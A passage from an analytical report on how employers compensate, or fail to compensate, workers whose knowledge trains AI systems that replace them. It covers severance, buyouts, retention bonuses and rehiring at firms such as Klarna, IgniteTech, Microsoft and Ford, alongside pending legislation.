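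The bills in Congress mostly deal with what happens after someone loses a job. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which has sponsors from both parties, would make companies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. A Senate Democratic bill would extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Senator Mark Kelly's bill would tax large technology companies to pay for training and a stronger safety net, according to its supporters (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026, *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act*). The tax would be a rough way to charge AI developers for what they learned from workers, much like the fund contributions that advertisers owe for invented performers.

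China may write its own rules into law. In May the State Council, the country's cabinet, announced that it was working on comprehensive AI legislation, and a growing number of court cases has increased the pressure for it, according to *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify* (Zhang, 2026). For now, a Chinese employer that wants to replace people with AI has to rely on a handful of published cases.

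## What companies have offered, and what their records show

Where no contract or law sets the terms, employers decide what to tell the people whose work trains their AI and what to pay them. Most public information about those decisions comes from the companies, which publish their successes but seldom the terms they offered. HR Brew reported that even employers arranging courses for people they had laid off were reluctant to talk about it publicly.

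### Silence, severance and buyouts

Many employers say nothing about jobs until the layoff, as Jill found at Oracle and Kathryn Sullivan at the Commonwealth Bank. Laid-off workers who helped train the software usually get the same severance as colleagues who didn't.

The amounts vary a lot. Meta offered the American staff it laid off this spring 16 weeks' base pay plus two weeks for each year of service, according to WorldatWork's *Workspan Daily News Bytes for April 24, 2026* (2026). Oracle's former employees asked for the same formula and didn't get it. The claims handler, with fourteen years' service and pay of 6,000 a month, would receive about 61,000 on Meta's terms and 25,000 on Oracle's.

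Both sums are larger than the 18,000 needed to compensate her for helping the insurer, but neither gives her a reason to help, because she would collect her severance whether the insurer laid her off after 6 months or after 18. Severance is a stronger incentive for someone who could otherwise have kept her job indefinitely, if it is large enough and the company promises it before the training starts.

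Other companies pay employees to leave. In October 2026, Microsoft offered voluntary buyouts to about 60,000 employees, roughly a quarter of its workforce (CBS News, *Microsoft offers buyouts to 60,000 workers as it pours money into AI*, 2026). About a week later, Google extended its own buyout programme to Canada, France, Germany, Japan and Switzerland (Mion, *Google expands voluntary buyouts to 5 countries*, 2026). In Germany, employers must compare colleagues' age and length of service for a layoff but not for a buyout.

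A buyout doesn't reward employees for passing on what they know before they leave. It also appeals most to people with good offers elsewhere, who may be the ones the company most needs to learn from.

### Bonuses for staying

Disney's offer to its IT staff is the closest documented case to the completion bonus in the economic models, because workers who refused to train their successors lost money. No employer appears to have publicly described such a bonus for training an AI system. Bonuses for staying until a fixed date are better documented, though the clearest examples don't involve AI.

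Starbucks asked roughly 100 employees in Seattle to move to Nashville, and offered at least $15,000 to those who declined if they stayed until the end of 2026. In June 2025, the US Agency for International Development offered about 800 people two months' extra pay if they stayed until early September, so that it could close down properly. The agency's terms come from Bloomberg Law's *USAID Offers Workers Bonuses to Stay Until They’re Laid Off* (2025).

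So employers can afford payments of roughly the size the models require. The agency offered two months' pay for about three months' work, and the claims handler would need three months' pay for six months of teaching. But these bonuses reward attendance, so a Starbucks employee who came to work until December without explaining her job to anyone would presumably still get her $15,000.

### Klarna's promises and Microsoft's transfers

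Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, launched a customer-service chatbot in early 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that December that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had won his staff over to AI by promising them part of any productivity gains as faster salary growth. According to Fortune (2026), he said in February 2026 that he expected the workforce to shrink from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20% of employees leave each year.

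Klarna gives up little by avoiding layoffs. If it replaced nobody who left, its workforce would fall from 3,000 to 2,400 after one year and 1,920 after two. It could therefore meet the 2030 target while replacing about half of the people who leave.

The pay promise was worth more. Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half* reports that Klarna raised pay by 60% while it halved its staff through departures and a hiring freeze. If Klarna had started with 100 people earning 100 each, halving the staff would have saved 5,000, and the raises would have returned 3,000 of that, or three-fifths, to the remaining employees. The true share is probably smaller, because average pay also rises when lower-paid people leave and nobody replaces them.

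But the people whose work the chatbot took over mostly weren't Klarna's employees. According to Klarna's account in *This CEO laid off nearly 80% of his staff* (Lichtenberg, 2025), outside contractors ran its customer service and charged by the volume of work. Klarna says the chatbot cut the number of full-time agents needed from about 3,000 to 2,300, and the contractors moved the other 700 to different clients. Siemiatkowski's promises did not cover those agents. His own staff could welcome AI partly because it first replaced contractors' work rather than theirs.

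Avoiding layoffs doesn't keep a job the same, either. In September 2025 Klarna moved people from marketing, engineering and legal work into customer service, according to *Klarna Redeploys Staff to Customer Service* (Fisher, 2025), which cites a Business Insider report based on accounts from three employees. An engineer who resigns to avoid answering customers' questions counts as a natural departure. The chief executive of the software company Syndio describes a similar case in *We laid him off. Then we hired him back* (Colacurcio, 2026). In May 2026 Syndio gave some of its remaining staff more responsibility, a quota and the chance to earn more. Several people the chief executive had expected to keep resigned within a few months.

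Microsoft has moved people to new roles on a larger scale. In July 2026 it said it had transferred more than 4,000 employees over the previous year, while announcing cuts of 2.1% of its workforce, or roughly 5,000 people. The transfers are a substantial alternative to layoffs, though Microsoft didn't say how many were because of AI. Its buyout offer followed three months later.

### Credit for builders, dismissal for resisters

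Companies rarely publish the terms they offer people who build AI tools. The most detailed public terms come from the consulting firm whose field experiment offers half of its participants credit for the AI coworkers they build. The experiment has no results yet.

The best-known example of the opposite approach is the business-software company IgniteTech. In early 2023 its chief executive, Eric Vaughan, decided to center the whole company on AI. On "AI Mondays" nobody, including the sales staff, could work on anything else, and the company paid for tools and classes. According to *This tech CEO fired 80% of his workforce over AI resistance* (Stoller, 2026), Vaughan told a conference that this took a fifth of payroll for a quarter. That is about 13 days' pay for each person, or 5% of a year's payroll.

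Some people refused outright. Technical staff resisted most, pointing to what AI couldn't do, while sales and marketing staff were keener. Vaughan saw the resistance as a lack of belief, but in 2023 the engineers may have been right about the tools. By the first quarter of 2024 IgniteTech had replaced nearly 80% of its staff, according to headcount figures that Fortune reviewed. Vaughan would say only that this meant hundreds of people. Neither article mentions what severance they received.

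Vaughan reports excellent results. IgniteTech's operating earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation were nearly 75% of revenue at the end of 2024. The company also launched two AI products and bought another company, Khoros. Without the margin from before 2023, nobody can tell how much the new staff contributed. In 2025 Vaughan said he would do it again but did not recommend it to others. By June 2026 he was saying he should have started with the replacements.

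IgniteTech mostly asked its staff to learn to use AI, not to teach an AI their jobs. It then hired "AI innovation specialists" across the company, so other people replaced most of those who left. Threats like Vaughan's can also hurt an employer that needs its workers' knowledge. They discourage open refusal, but a frightened employee can attend every AI Monday and still leave the important exceptions out of her notes.

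### What the payments reward

The models recommend a payment that depends on finishing the training. A simple way to check whether a reward has this condition is to ask if someone who taught the company nothing would still get it.

| Employer | What it offered | What people had to do | Would someone who taught nothing still get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disney | Severance or a bonus | Train a human successor | No |
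| Starbucks | At least $15,000 | Stay until the end of 2026 | Presumably |
| US Agency for International Development | Two months' pay | Stay until early September 2025 | Presumably |
| Meta | 16 weeks' pay plus two weeks per year of service | Nothing, once laid off | Yes |
| Klarna | Faster salary growth | Stay employed | Yes |
| Consulting firm | Recognition, promotion prospects, portable intellectual property | Build an AI coworker | Possibly, by building a poor one |
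| IgniteTech | Continued employment | Take up AI | Yes |

Most of these employers made their offers in advance. Some offers are easy to believe, since anyone can check, for example, whether a Starbucks employee was still there on 31 December. Siemiatkowski promised no specific amount, so staff could hardly have enforced his promise. But pay did rise, which should make his next promise more believable. The consulting firm's offer comes closest to paying for knowledge, though it would be hard to hold the firm to a promise about promotion "chances".

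Gans and Landry expect completion payments only where both sides can verify that the training is finished and the firm can promise enough money. The absence of such payments from the public record is consistent with this, but companies could also be paying them under confidentiality agreements. Gans and Landry also expect that in some companies wages could rise while a system learns, then fall for the workers who remain. Klarna's raises went to staff in general, including people who had no part in training its chatbot, so they don't clearly fit the first half of that pattern.

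A firm may have good reasons to avoid the payment. One is that paying tells workers a layoff is coming. If the insurer says nothing and the claims handler works out the plan anyway, she withholds all she can, and the delay costs the insurer 48,000. A bonus of 18,000 would prevent this, so saying nothing is cheaper on average as long as the insurer puts the chance of her finding out below 37.5%. That threshold is her monthly rent of 1,500 divided by the insurer's monthly saving of 4,000, so it stays the same however long she could delay the system.

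An employer whose staff believe they are improving their own tools may well estimate a lower chance. The calculation also leaves out other drawbacks of telling her. She might find another job halfway through the training, or warn colleagues in the next department the insurer wants to automate. If the system turned out to be useless, the insurer would have frightened its staff needlessly.

Companies may also already have the material they need to train AI. Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work* attributes the success of Klarna's chatbot to clear instructions and good documentation, as if the company were training a new employee. Once Klarna owned that documentation, it owed the people who wrote it nothing more. Recording workers has its limits, though. Gans and Landry cite a survey by Cullen and colleagues in which 91% of full-time American workers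 named at least one way to limit the data their employer collects.

Budgets are another obstacle to paying claims handlers for their knowledge. Stoller quotes a Deloitte executive on a study in which companies spent 93% of their AI budgets on technology and 7% on helping their workforce adopt it. A manager would have to take the money from that 7%, which also pays for training courses, or argue for a new kind of expense.

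### Hiring people back

Klarna became the standard example of a company that regretted replacing people, but it kept its chatbot, and its test of new human agents was small. Finextra reports that in 2025 Siemiatkowski admitted that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered, and that he began testing a new group of remote agents. Klarna told Lichtenberg that its contractor had rehired just two people for the test. CX Dive reported that the chatbot still handled two-thirds of customer inquiries, and that one aim of the test was to replace the outsourced agents. The number of outsourced agents had meanwhile fallen further, to 2,200.

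By November 2025 Klarna was saying that its chatbot did the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, according to CX Dive (2025). An analyst at the research firm Forrester thought the company had "overpivoted" to AI, which seems about right. Klarna kept the automation but gave up the idea that it hardly needed people in customer service.

There is little evidence that lost know-how caused Klarna's trouble. Siemiatkowski blamed cost-cutting, and the 700 agents were still working for the contractors, so Klarna could probably have got some of them back. The Commonwealth Bank reversed course because it had misjudged how much work there was.

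Ford offers much stronger evidence. Charles Poon, its vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly expected that giving AI its design requirements would produce a high-quality car. Experienced people had left before passing on what they knew, so the automated tools amplified weak inputs instead of catching design flaws (Stan, 2026, *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong*). Ford then brought in 350 veterans over three years to train junior engineers and reprogram the tools (Fortune, 2026).

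According to Stan's article, Ford rehired some of the 350, newly hired others and promoted the rest, contrary to headlines that it rehired them all. Some came from suppliers. The case shows that Ford lost knowledge it needed, but not that AI pushed out the earlier experts, because Poon was vague about why they had left.

Ford's results support Poon's explanation but don't prove it. In June 2026 the company came first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's new-car quality ranking, for the first time in 16 years. Motor1 notes that Ford had set the record for recalls the year before, but recalls often involve cars built years earlier, so both can be true. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that quality improvements had saved "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Retail Gazette's *Ford rehires veteran engineers as AI quality systems disappoint* (2026).

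Even $200 million would come to more than $570,000 for each of the 350 veterans. They weren't responsible for all of it, and part of their value came from finding faults themselves. Still, paying the departing experts generously to stay a few months and pass on what they knew would have cost a small fraction of that amount.

It is harder to say how common such regrets are. Colacurcio cites an April 2026 study by the staffing firm Robert Half, in which three in ten employers had eliminated positions after introducing AI and later restored them. But Robert Half makes money when companies hire, and an employer might restore a position because business picked up. Syndio's own case is also mixed. It laid off Jonathan Vidales, a labour economist who had worked there for five years, and rehired him three months later when he applied for a newly opened role. Some of the talent Colacurcio says she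 lost had resigned over their new terms, and better AI would not have prevented that.

Johnson (2026) argues in *Will Companies Pay Later for Today's AI-Driven Layoffs?* that rehiring will become a widespread problem. He reasons that AI lets companies do more, so they meet more of the unusual cases it handles badly, after dismissing the people who knew how to deal with them. He offers no new data, but cites older estimates that replacing an employee costs 50% to 200% of a year's salary, or between 36,000 and 144,000 for the claims handler. If the insurer thinks it might need her again, 18,000 for a thorough handover looks cheap. But Johnson's argument gets weaker as AI gets better at unusual cases, and Ford's early tools are a poor guide to what a company could buy now.

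### AI as the stated reason

In May 2026 American employers announced 97,000 job cuts and blamed AI for 40% of them, or about 39,000, according to figures from Challenger, Gray and Christmas that Colacurcio quotes. That one month accounted for more than a quarter of all the cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of the year, so the total probably depends heavily on what a few large companies choose to say in a given month.

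Companies can benefit from attributing job cuts to AI. Klarna was preparing to sell shares to the public when it began advertising its chatbot's savings, and a company that shrinks because of AI sounds more promising than one that hired too many people. Colacurcio borrows two terms from Julie Averill, a former executive at the clothing company Lululemon. "AI washing" is crediting job cuts to efficiency that doesn't exist yet, and "AI wishing" is believing that AI will fix a problem just because a company adopts it. Workers lose their jobs either way, but a company that expected too much of AI is more likely to ask them to come back.

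Companies' spending on AI often explains job cuts better than AI's abilities do. Microsoft and Google offered buyouts while investing heavily in AI, and a buyout open to a quarter of the workforce is poorly suited to removing only the jobs that software can do. Meta and Oracle also needed money to fund their AI spending.

Klarna makes a better case that AI did the work, because it says its number of agents fell from 3,000 to 2,300 after the chatbot arrived. Few companies that attribute layoffs to AI provide this much evidence. The figures are Klarna's own, and customers' questions may have changed too, but the claim is specific enough that its contractors could contradict it.

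Public claims can also hide jobs that AI did eliminate. Klarna says it laid nobody off, although CX Dive reported in November that it did. If Klarna is right, it halved its workforce without any layoffs, and a count of announced job cuts would miss all the jobs it shed.
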